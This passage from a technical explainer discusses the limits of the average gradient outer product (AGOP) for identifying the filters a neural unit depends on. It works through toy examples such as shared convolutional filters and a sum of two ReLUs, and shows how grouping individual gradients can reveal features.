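The proof that the AGOP's range lies in the relevant subspace helps little if that subspace is most of the input space. For example, if a unit adds up the squared outputs of one 5-by-5 filter at every position of a 28-by-28 image, its relevant subspace has 576 of the 784 input dimensions, one for each position of the filter. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) estimates that a model was sensitive to about 94 of 784 dimensions around handwritten digits, and to 1,064 dimensions, about a third of the total, around small color photographs. These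 figures describe whole models, and an individual unit may depend on fewer dimensions.

For a filter that repeats across positions, the researcher can compute gradients with respect to patches, as in the convolutional version of the ansatz. This helps with the toy unit (x₁ − x₂)² + (x₂ − x₃)² + (x₃ − x₄)² from the visual cortex section. Under Gaussian noise, the unit's ordinary AGOP has the same eigenvectors as the STC, so it does not show the shared filter either. If the researcher treats the three pairs of neighbors as separate inputs, every gradient is a multiple of that filter, (1, −1). The researcher has to know which patches the network compares, but the architecture specifies them.

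A deep unit can also combine many different features. In that case, the researcher can take gradients with respect to the activations of an earlier layer, where the unit may depend on fewer directions, but still has to explain what those directions represent in the image.

### From eigenvectors to features

Like the STC, the AGOP has difficulty separating a unit's filters. For the triple product, all three nonzero eigenvalues are 1, so any three perpendicular directions in the subspace are equally valid eigenvectors. The AGOP's eigenvalues are also never negative, unlike those of the average Hessian, so they don't distinguish a filter that suppresses the unit from one that excites it. To tell them apart, the researcher has to plot the activation against the filter's output, as Wingert and colleagues did.

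The individual gradients contain more information than their average outer product. Suppose the unit computes max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂) and the four sign combinations of x₁ and x₂ are equally likely. The AGOP's eigenvectors then point along (1, 1) and (1, −1), and neither is one of the unit's filters. However, a quarter of the gradients are (1, 0), a quarter are (0, 1), a quarter are (1, 1), and the rest are zero. Grouping the gradients therefore reveals both filters and shows that both are sometimes active at once. In a deep network, the gradient may differ for almost every photograph, so the groups may be much harder to find.
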